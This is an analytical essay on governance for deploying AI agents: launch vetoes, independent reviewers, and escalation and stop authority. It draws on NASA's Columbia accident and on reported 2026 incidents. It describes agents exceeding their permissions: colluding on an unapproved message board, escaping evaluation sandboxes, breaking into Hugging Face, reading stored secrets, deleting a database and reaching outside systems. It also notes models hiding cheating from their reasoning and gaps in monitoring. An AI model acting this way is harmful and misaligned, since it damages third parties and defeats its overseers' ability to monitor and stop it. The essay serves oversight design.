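The three lines model gives no one below the board of directors a veto. The second line challenges, the third line reports, and the directors can act on what they hear, if necessary by replacing the chief executive. A company can therefore have three well-staffed lines and still launch an agent that two of them think is unsafe. This may be acceptable for a risk that builds up over years, but it isn't much use when the launch is due before the audit committee next meets.

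The model is also widely used but unproven. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% reported that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people who bring in revenue, lack the skills to challenge them, and see only what the first line chooses to show. Evaluators at an AI company could easily have all three problems.

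AI companies have published little about a third line, internal audit. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), seven of 12 companies scored zero for internal audit in their safety frameworks, and the best, Microsoft, scored 50%. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model itself, which go out of date quickly, need scarce specialists and directly delay releases, with audits of governance, which are cheaper, last longer and cause little delay. A sensible first job for an internal auditor would be to check, for instance, whether executives had answered every written challenge in the past six months, although this wouldn't block a deployment.

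### The argument for a veto

The case for going further than challenge and audit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who answer for delivery are under pressure to discount risk.
2. Advisers whom those people appoint share the pressure.
3. The evidence about an agent leaves room for judgement, so pressure can change the decision.
4. Therefore, someone outside the delivery line must be able to block a deployment.

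An executive might object to the first premise because a disaster would hurt the company too. Schuett gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. OpenAI's recent decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's recent decision to postpone a training run also support the objection.

A company bears nearly the whole cost of a delay but only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $10 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying out $2 billion, its own expected loss is only $2 million, and it does better by launching. Even careful people who calculated the risk correctly could make that decision.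 Bard's mistakes were also embarrassing in public, and companies already have the most reason to prevent failures of that kind.

The premise is only that the pressure exists, so a few cautious decisions don't refute it. It is harder to establish how strong that pressure is at a particular company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general alleges OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", but that is a claim in a lawsuit.

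A reviewer with no launch date to meet may still count only the company's losses, and would then reach the same answer as the executive. To get a different answer, the company has to instruct the reviewer to count harm to people outside the company too.

Advisers appointed by an executive can still tell the executive things they don't want to hear. A good adviser has a professional reputation to protect, and a sensible executive wants to learn about problems before they become public. Appointed advisers may also hear more than an inspector would, because builders will tell a trusted colleague about a fix they have doubts about but may hide it from an inspector.

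Executives usually pressure advisers indirectly rather than ordering them to approve a deployment. They decide who gets reappointed, whose team grows and who gets invited to the next meeting, and they gradually stop consulting an adviser who objects to everything. The best reason to doubt a veto is that its holder would face more of this pressure, because an executive can ignore an inconvenient adviser but has to win over or replace an inconvenient veto holder. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence even internal auditors, whose main qualification is supposed to be their independence.

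A veto needs stronger protection than a right to advise. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose asking who can fire the reviewer and who pays the reviewer's pension. They also cite NASA's rule that a separate team, with its own managers and budget, must check software on which astronauts' lives depend. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, ask for an oversight body that makes binding decisions, controls its own membership and has funding the company can't take back. They belong to the board Meta set up to review its content decisions, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of it. These protections make capture harder, but a reviewer may still hesitate to block a friend's project.

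It is a good idea to fix the pass marks for launch in advance, but this would not make a veto unnecessary because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, rules move discretion rather than eliminate it. Someone still has to choose the tests, decide whether they resemble real use, and judge whether a half-finished test counts. At the invented company, 100,000 clean test sessions were consistent with both no disasters a year and 22. Staff at the leading laboratories disagree about their own unreleased models, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which relays reporting by Axios. Some think companies may need to restrict access to the most capable systems, while others question whether to keep training better ones at all.

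But if the evidence is that unclear, the outsider is guessing too, and it isn't obvious why the outsider's guess should override the executive's.

### What a second decision-maker adds

An outsider's judgement can be useful even if it is no better than the executive's, as long as the two tend to be wrong about different deployments. Suppose a company considers 100 deployments, and 10 are unsafe. If the executive wrongly approves 20% of the unsafe ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones, the company deploys two unsafe agents and rejects nine safe ones.

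The company could add a second reviewer who makes mistakes at the same rates, but independently, and require both to approve each deployment. Both would approve an unsafe agent 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time, so on average only 0.4 of the 10 would get through. They would both approve a safe agent 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time, so the company would refuse about 17 of the 90 instead of nine. On average, the veto would prevent 1.6 unsafe deployments and block 8.1 more safe ones. It is worth having if an unsafe deployment does more than about five times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

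Even if everyone is honest, there is a practical reason for the reviewer to be independent. A reviewer who reads the same summary as the executive and has the same boss will tend to make the same mistakes, and if the two always agree, the veto changes nothing.

Critics of outside vetoes argue that the builders know the agent best, and that a reviewer who has never worked on it will miss real dangers and be alarmed by harmless quirks. In the same calculation, if this reviewer approves half of the unsafe agents and refuses 30% of the safe ones, the veto prevents one unsafe deployment and blocks about 24 more good ones. For the veto to be worthwhile, an unsafe deployment would have to be more than 24 times as harmful as refusing a safe one. That might be true of an agent that could attack other companies' networks, but it is unlikely to be true of one that drafts meeting notes, so a company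 should probably reserve the veto for high-risk deployments. It will also struggle to find good reviewers, because, as Schuett notes, few people have expertise in both AI and internal audit.

Delay is a drawback even when the reviewer eventually agrees. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal audit might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the methods. A veto holder can also delay for bad reasons, because people will blame them for a disaster but rarely notice the benefits lost when an agent never launches. A deadline helps, provided that missing it doesn't count as approval. If the reviewer hasn't decided within ten working days, the question can go automatically to someone senior to both the reviewer and the delivery team.

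Responsibility may also become diluted. Schuett quotes a criticism of the three lines model: "When there are several people in charge—no one really is". An executive may send up a borderline case because a reviewer will check it later, while the reviewer assumes that the executive had good reason to send it. The company can reduce this problem by recording the two decisions separately. The executive still accepts the residual risk by name, and the reviewer records only what they checked and that they found no ground to block. After an accident, the executive can't claim that the reviewer approved the risk.

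The argument survives these objections, but with a weaker conclusion. Its premises support letting an outsider hold a deployment until someone above the delivery executive has ruled on it. They don't show that the outsider's refusal must be final, which would put one person's judgement beyond challenge in a field where nobody's judgement is very reliable. An override should be possible but rare, and the person who makes it should put it in writing and sign it.

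### The loss of the space shuttle Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing at about 850 kilometres an hour. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

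The shuttle programme had to meet a schedule and a budget, but it could also grant waivers to fly without meeting technical safety requirements. According to Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, board member Stephen Turcotte objected that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The programme's budget and workforce had each shrunk by more than 40% over the previous decade. The White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation, and its managers wanted to prove themselves by launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. They dismissed suggestions that this would be difficult.

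Nobody could see from the launch footage how badly the foam had damaged the wing. One camera had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus because of a poorly maintained lens, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Spaceflight Now reports that the analysts had never seen such a large piece strike so late in the ascent, so they decided to ask for pictures of the shuttle taken from the ground.

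Shuttle managers called off the request after finding nobody with a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers couldn't show that the damage was serious enough to justify the request without the pictures themselves. NASA never obtained them. The investigators found that the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the strike, was well led and had the right expertise. But its charter was "fuzzy" and it had little direct connection to the managers running the mission, which the investigators considered the main reason for the poor communication about the debris.

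After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress ordered NASA to create safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they were supposed to oversee. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office without giving its head that authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on the programmes for money. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place when Columbia broke up in 2003.

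A task force had proposed a veto a year before the accident. Under its plan, an independent safety function would hold one of "three keys" needed to certify a launch, and NASA and its main contractor would hold the other two. The investigators didn't think the plan was perfect, but they agreed that an independent function should be able to halt launch preparations.

The main organisational proposal of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board was an independent Technical Engineering Authority. According to Spaceflight Now, it would be responsible for technical requirements and every waiver of them, would decide what counted as an anomaly, and would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This power is narrower than a general veto, because the programme could still fly a shuttle that met its requirements but couldn't waive them itself. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to let the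 executive approve deployments that pass every agreed test, while only somebody outside the delivery team's reporting line could excuse a missing or failed one. That would cause much less delay than a second opinion on every deployment, and the reviewer could concentrate on the cases where pressure to deploy is most likely to matter.

Columbia is good evidence that a safety team's budget and reporting line matter, because NASA left both largely unchanged through 17 years of warnings. It is weaker evidence for a veto. The investigators found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis and failed to speak up, and people who see no problem won't use a veto. NASA had also told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". Because the investigation began with a disaster, it doesn't show how many programmes without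 an independent authority have run safely for decades.

The comparison with AI agents fails in several ways. Most importantly, waivers presuppose requirements. NASA had detailed specifications for its foam and tiles, whereas AI companies are still working out what a sufficient test would be. If the requirement is to "sufficiently minimise" risk, anyone can argue that the agent already meets it, which leaves an authority over waivers with little to do. Some models also appear to behave differently when they are being observed, which foam does not.

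Shuttles and AI agents differ less in how often they launch than in how much they change afterwards. NASA was planning four shuttle flights a year, and Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models appeared about every 110 days. A shuttle didn't gain new capabilities mid-mission, while the invented company's agent got a new model and a new password within a month of its approval. A reviewer present only on launch day would have missed both changes. However, a company can often withdraw an agent's access after discovering a problem, while Columbia's crew had no similarly simple remedy.

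### Risk managers at American banks

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) provides broader evidence than a single accident can on whether independent risk managers generally reduce risk. It studies US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. For the 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed holding companies organised risk management, and combined it into a Risk Management Index, a score for the strength and independence of each company's risk function.

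During the 2008 financial crisis, companies that had a higher index beforehand had lower tail risk, meaning less exposure to rare but extreme losses. They also had fewer bad loans and better returns. This may be because their risk managers had limited risky investments before the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with a high index in 2006 held fewer of the private mortgage-backed securities that soon caused heavy losses.

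The same pattern held over a longer period, from 1995 to 2010, when a higher index in one period went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets later. Because the index was measured first, it is less likely that low risk caused the high score.

These headline results show the direction of the effect but not its size. "Lower tail risk" could mean a saving that justifies a large risk department or one that barely covers the department's salaries, so an AI company can't use the results to decide how much independence is worth paying for.

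The study is also observational, because nobody assigned strong risk managers to banks at random. Cautious bankers may both hire powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officers didn't cause the caution. In their analysis of 2000 to 2008, Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by controlling for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution between banks.

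That comparison doesn't account for differences that change over time. If a bank gets a cautious new chief executive who strengthens the risk office and sells the mortgage securities in the same year, the index rises and the risk falls, even if the risk office did nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli report that their result holds when they also control for risk and risk controls influencing each other over time. This makes the finding more convincing, but statistical controls can't fully replace random assignment.

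The index measures strength and independence together, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit came from the power to refuse, a seat near the top of the company or better analysis. Banks also have long records of bad loans to learn from, and their shareholders bear many of the losses. Evaluators of AI agents have far less history to learn from, and an AI company can survive an accident that ruins somebody else. The study is moderately good evidence that companies benefit from a strong, independent risk function, but it provides little evidence about vetoes.

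### An evaluator who reports to the head of research

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI developer tests agents before the company's own staff use them. She reports to the head of research, who is responsible for getting the agents finished. She needs the builders to give her the right version, repair the test environment and explain odd results. The company announces that no agent may go into use without her consent.

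She has a formal veto, but her review doesn't meet the definition of independent, because the person who sets her pay and promotion wants the deployment to go ahead. She also fails all three parts of the NASA test, since her manager, her budget and much of her technical knowledge come from the research side. Despite her title, she would probably count as first line in the table above. She is a little like the Debris Assessment Team, which had the expertise to investigate but not the standing to get what it needed.

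The delivery team could defeat an outside reviewer's veto just by responding slowly. Suppose the team, busy with its own deadline, answers her questions on Wednesday instead of Monday and leaves the test environment broken for another day. By Friday she has finished 60% of the tests and found nothing alarming. If she must show a danger to block the agent, it launches before she has finished. Requiring her to finish before launch would give the team a strong reason to answer promptly, because its delays would hold up its own launch.

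The burden of proof may therefore matter more than whether the outside reviewer has a veto. The company can change who bears that burden in an afternoon. Changing the reviewer's reporting line takes longer, but she should answer to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, such as the chief risk officer, and that person should set her pay and protect her budget. The head of research could appeal against her refusal to an executive above them both, but couldn't quietly replace her with someone easier to work with.

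She would still depend on the builders for technical help, and moving her to another building would probably make her worse at her job. It would be better to reduce the favours she needs from them. She could have her own copy of the test environment, direct access to each version of the model, and a set of test prompts the builders have never seen. An internal auditor could sit in when she and the builders discuss the results, which Schuett suggests as a way to challenge biased readings of them.

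A company of six people may have no chief risk officer, no auditor and only one person who understands the agent. That person would also be its builder, so giving them a veto wouldn't provide an outside check. The company could still require somebody else to agree before it skips a test. Even an accountant who can't judge the agent can see that the test hasn't been done.

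## Detecting trouble, escalating it and stopping an agent

An evaluator's power to delay a launch doesn't help once the agent is running. The company then depends on whoever first notices a problem, often an engineer on call at night, and on what that person is allowed to do about it. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed agents getting around their restrictions, but OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face in July.

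### Monitoring, escalation, stopping and investigation

Monitoring means watching an agent for signs of trouble, whether a person reads the logs or software flags suspicious commands. The resulting alerts have no effect until somebody acts on them.

Escalation means passing a concern or decision to someone with more authority, under a stated rule and time limit. An example is "Phone the head of security within 15 minutes if an agent gets out of a closed environment." "Tell your manager if you're worried" doesn't qualify, because it leaves the employee to decide what is worrying and the manager to decide when to answer.

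Stop authority is the power to halt an agent or a training run without first getting someone else's consent. An engineer who has to call a director first can only request a stop. Stop authority also differs from a veto over a launch. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, has said the committee can request delays to a release until the company meets certain conditions, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. The committee's four directors can do this over several days, but they can't monitor an agent that works through the night.

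According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigators to find out which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether training had rewarded the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. A company that waits for those answers before stopping an agent could leave it running all that time.

### From the alert to the restart

Each step between an alert and a restart needs someone responsible for it, and nearly every step needs a time limit. The limits suggested below are for an agent that could seriously harm outsiders within hours, such as one being tested for cyberattack skills with its safeguards off.

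| Step | Who is responsible | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Operators, who run the monitor | 15 minutes after the suspicious activity |
| Human review | On-call responder from security or safety | 30 minutes, then a halt unless the responder can show that the alert is false |
| Halt | The same responder, or the monitor itself for the worst breaches | 1 minute after the decision |
| Executive notice | Incident lead, who runs the response | 1 hour after the halt |
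| Notice to outsiders | One executive, chosen in advance | 24 hours after the first good evidence that the agent affected them |
| Restart | Deciding executive, with the evaluators' written agreement | None, because it depends on evidence |

The limits should depend on how fast the agent can do damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, before any reviewer could have finished reading an alert. To prevent harm that fast, a company needs narrow permissions or an automatic block, because human intervention can only prevent what the agent would do next.

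Executives learn of the halt afterwards, because an executive who had to approve it first might be asleep or on a plane. Affected people outside the company may need to change their passwords the same day, and a two-line message is enough to tell them so. Notifying them is the step a company is most tempted to delay, because it would rather wait until it can give a complete account.

A programme manager should prepare these steps rather than be one of them. That means keeping the rota and phone numbers current, rehearsing a halt, and checking that each responder knows they may stop an agent on their own.

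### How the Hugging Face attack unfolded inside OpenAI

The attack began in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit software flaws, which OpenAI ran with some safeguards off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

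OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) provides most of the following chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Traced a network alert to an ExploitGym run and its message board, and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
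| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Found that agents had taken over an internal software service, shut it down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, about any effect on OpenAI's data |
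| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | Received another alert and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI's responders | Connected their agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |

The staff on call on 27 June had the right facts two weeks before the break-in. It isn't clear why they let the run continue, but a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, so it is easy to dismiss an alarm from one as expected.

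Eight days later, the leaders handling the takeover of the software service didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Their teams closed the security holes they had found, and the evaluations restarted. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board. The May team, the June responders and the July leaders each knew part of what had happened. A shared incident log might have brought this information together, if someone had been required to read every earlier alert about an evaluation before restarting it. That would be a good task for a programme manager.

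A security tool monitored OpenAI's computer systems throughout, but the monitors that read a model's written reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called keeping track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". He wasn't neutral, since OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, but it is hard to see why an evaluation of hacking skill with safeguards off wasn't in the highest-risk group.

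Hugging Face discovered and contained the attack itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI itself might be a victim. Three days later, OpenAI's responders linked the agents to the attack when they found Hugging Face passwords and access tokens among files the agents had stored with another company.

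By then the attack had been over for a week. According to METR, it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were involved, so it can't have ended those runs in response to the attack.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. Authority to stop a model is less useful if nobody has a list of where it is running.

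OpenAI's technical report dates events like these to the minute, but its timeline doesn't show when an executive first heard about any of them. The report mentions only that the response teams reported regularly to executive leadership once OpenAI understood the scope.

Almost all of this organisational history is OpenAI's own account. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They examined how the agents behaved, but their remit did not include OpenAI's investigation of the attack or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR discloses that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike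 to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was also advising OpenAI on its response.

Still, a company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, as these do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises them as several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the attack that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they "should have".

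### OpenAI's new alert and halt times

After the attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It has also published several figures for how fast the new system works. These are all self-reported, and they are not all the same kind of evidence.

| Figure | What it measures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
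| 30 minutes | From the monitoring system surfacing worrying activity to an alert | Target |
| 30 minutes | Time responders have to show that a severe alert is false before they must pause the activity | Internal rule |
| 35 seconds | Longest time from a stop instruction to the end of the model's output | OpenAI's claim about its own system |
| More than 30 hours | Warning the new monitors would have given before the Hugging Face break-in | Simulation |
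| 15 minutes | Time to flag an agent that got out on 20 September | Real event |

The second rule is probably the most important change. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert stops unless responders can conclusively show that nothing is wrong, so those who are unsure after half an hour no longer have to persuade anyone that the danger is real.

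The monitors also cover far more activity. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. For Astra, they cover every use with tools. OpenAI explained in a post of 29 October, described by NDTV Profit, that lightweight detectors first screen a model's internal activity, and AI reviewers and investigators then examine anything suspicious. Because the detectors can miss things, the reviewers also receive a random 5% of the activity that passed. The most sensitive work skips the detectors and goes straight to the reviewers.

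Those reviewers check at the end of every agent turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If an agent misbehaves just after a check, 30 minutes could pass before the next one. The alert could take another 30 minutes and the responders 30 more, so the agent might run for about an hour and a half before anyone had to stop it. That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, which took days to develop, but far too slow for PocketOS. Some critical alerts can now pause the work automatically, which removes the responders' 30 minutes.

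Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced on 9 November, stops an AI model in 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job receives an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone cancels the ID, the job gets no more output from the model. OpenAI didn't want a safety control to depend on researchers' own code, which changes constantly. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. In November that safeguard covered frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

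CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start with the instruction to stop, so they exclude the time taken to detect the problem and decide to act. The research process may also keep running without the model. For example, if an agent has already started a program that copies files, cutting off the agent may not end the copying. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has used the system.

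OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour of the Hugging Face agents through its newer monitors. An alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so they may do worse on an attack that nobody has studied. The replay also tests only whether an alert would come, not how staff would respond. In June, the alert came 14 days early, and the staff who investigated it let the run continue.

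### The training run of 20 September

A real incident tested OpenAI's new arrangements within a month of the company publishing its reports. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the expected automatic stop never came, and that this left people unsure whether the run was meant to end. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. An escape from a closed environment seems like the sort of breach the 30-minute rule was meant for, so the halt probably came about two hours late.

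The detection was excellent, but an automatic stop can make the people backing it up less effective. If staff expect software to halt anything dangerous, they may assume a run is safe because it is still going. A better rule would be for the responder to stop the run at once when an automatic stop fails, and find out why afterwards. Control Room addresses the mechanical part of the problem because it doesn't rely on the run to shut itself down.

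OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that the halt lasted 11 days, which is consistent with The Insider's report that work resumed on 1 October. Some of the work may have been paused for less time, because OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after it had stopped the first run.

OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so any other run that relied on the same barrier also lacked an argument for its safety. The pause was a response to that more than to the harm, which is why it lasted eleven days even though the agent had only sent a few questions to a chatbot and, as far as OpenAI has reported, harmed nobody. This seems right, because a more dangerous agent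 could have used the same gap.

### When the harm is at another organisation

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The access happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least a month later. It told the government between 10 and 40 days after that. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI contacted the victim on the day it found evidence of a connection. The dates alone don't explain the difference, but Hugging Face had already announced an attack, so OpenAI knew whom to contact and had an obvious reason to hurry.

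A developer can have decent reasons to delay reporting a possible breach. Its first guess about what its agent did may be wrong, and a false report of a breach at a health service would frighten many people. But the developer can see only what its agent sent and received. The Australian government has the portal's records, which may show whether anyone's details were exposed, and it can't start checking them until someone alerts it. A time limit that runs from the first good evidence, rather than from the end of the investigation, would keep a careful investigation from delaying the report for too long.

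It is hard to say who should have raised the alarm in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, because the evidence was split between two companies. Anthropic had the transcripts, which showed what the model was attempting, while its contractor Irregular was presumably better placed to see connections from its machines to the outside world. No alert reached anyone, so there was nothing to escalate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta has disclosed a similar problem.

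When two companies share an evaluation, their contract should settle, before the test starts, who receives alerts from each side's systems, who may stop the test, and who informs any victims. The safest arrangement lets either company stop the test alone but requires both to agree to restart it. A contractor may hesitate to interrupt an important client's work, so the contract should also guarantee that the contractor is paid in full if it stops a test in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

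Outsiders need a way to raise the alarm too. An organisation under attack by an agent can block it from its systems, but only the company running the agent can turn it off. Every developer that tests agents' cyberattack skills should therefore publish a phone number answered at any hour by someone with the authority to stop an agent.

### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

Stopping an agent should be easy, and many people should be able to do it. The on-call responder, the evaluators and the operators all see different signs of trouble, and if one of them stops the agent by mistake, the company usually loses some hours of work. Waiting for them to agree gives the agent time to do more harm. For the most severe breaches, the monitor should be able to stop the agent automatically, since no person will be fast enough.

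Some agents can't stop safely at an arbitrary moment. For example, stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database may leave the database unusable. Builders should give such an agent a safe state to return to, and operators should test before launch that it can do so, because responders will otherwise have good reason to hesitate before stopping it.

Restarting an agent should require more evidence than stopping it, and fewer people should have the authority to do it. The executive accepted the residual risk based on certain assumptions, such as that the network was closed, and a real incident usually shows that one of them was wrong. Turning the agent back on therefore means accepting the risk anew, and that decision belongs to the deciding executive. The evaluators should confirm in writing that the repair works, because the people who want the agent back are often the ones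 who repaired it.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows what can go wrong when staff check only that known holes are closed. An executive deciding on that restart would also have needed to ask why the agents had behaved as they did. After September, OpenAI required proof that the gap was closed and further attempts by its own teams to break the system. It also decided never to resume training the model that had got out.

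Who can restart a stopped agent can depend on what the review finds. If the responder who stopped it shows that the alarm was false and a second person agrees, the responder can restart the agent within minutes and tell the executive the next working day. If the alarm was real, or nobody is sure, the executive decides. The responder understands the alarm best, and if every restart needed an executive, responders might avoid stopping an agent at the weekend because it could take three days to restart.

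A small company may have to let the same person stop and restart an agent. That person should at least write down what changed between the stop and the restart.

Neither power covers a planned delay like Anthropic's in November, when its chief executive had time to weigh the downsides. A responder handling an alert doesn't have that time, and shouldn't have to consider the company's release schedule before stopping the agent.

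### What false alarms cost

Suppose the invented company's coding agent runs 2,000 sessions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. That is two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. At the highest rate of serious harm consistent with the company's tests, there would be about 22 dangerous sessions a year, and the monitor would catch 20 of them. About one alarm in 38 would then be real. If the builders' estimate of one dangerous session in a million is right, about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

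If a half-hour pause costs $500 and losing customers' records would cost $1 million, pausing on an alarm like that is worthwhile as long as at least one alarm in 2,000 is real. Even the lower figure justifies pausing. Pausing the whole agent for half an hour at every false alarm would take up 365 hours a year, or about 4% of its time. Pausing only the flagged session would cost almost nothing, but would fail against agents that work together, as they did in July.

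The greater harm from false alarms may be that responders become less attentive. A responder who has dismissed 300 false alarms in a row will expect the next to be false too, and will probably read it less carefully. Rotating staff helps a little. Planting test alarms also helps, because the company can then measure whether responders still catch the real ones. Above all, nobody should suffer for an honest mistake. Permission to stop work, like the one NASA said all its employees had, does little if the last person to use it became unpopular for doing so.

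Monitoring also costs money when it raises no alarms. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown. If that share were a quarter, monitoring would add about 5% to OpenAI's total computing.

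Models may learn to hide cheating from their written reasoning if training lowers their reward when that reasoning reveals it. OpenAI has seen agents keep cheating while hiding it in this way, NDTV Profit reports. So when one of these monitors flags something during training, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and has people investigate separately. This keeps the monitors useful for longer, but means OpenAI doesn't use them directly to train the bad behaviour away.

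### Employees who notice something first

As far as OpenAI's account shows, the earliest warning before the Hugging Face attack came from people rather than software. Members of an internal team noticed strange behaviour in late May, but what they knew never reached the leaders who needed it in July. An employee in that position has no automated alert to forward, only a feeling that something is wrong, and may not know who is responsible for dealing with it.

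A good channel for such concerns has a named recipient outside the employee's team, a deadline for a written answer, and a second person to contact if the answer is poor. It should accept half-formed worries. If the form requires proof of a policy violation, most people who have seen something odd won't submit it. Anonymity protects people who fear their manager, but it makes follow-up questions harder, and in a team of five, colleagues may still work out who made the report.

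California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain staff who report serious dangers, and from using contracts to silence them. Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors and officers at least quarterly.

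The Act's special protection has considerable gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a contractor or a builder who happens to notice something. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, that means a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The employee must also report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, so the Act doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

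An employee who saw agents leaving each other notes in May would have struggled to meet that standard, because the notes hadn't hurt anybody and broke no obvious law. California's general whistleblower law covers far more employees, but it also requires a suspected breach of the law. Legal protection is therefore weakest for the early, ambiguous warnings that would be most useful to the company.

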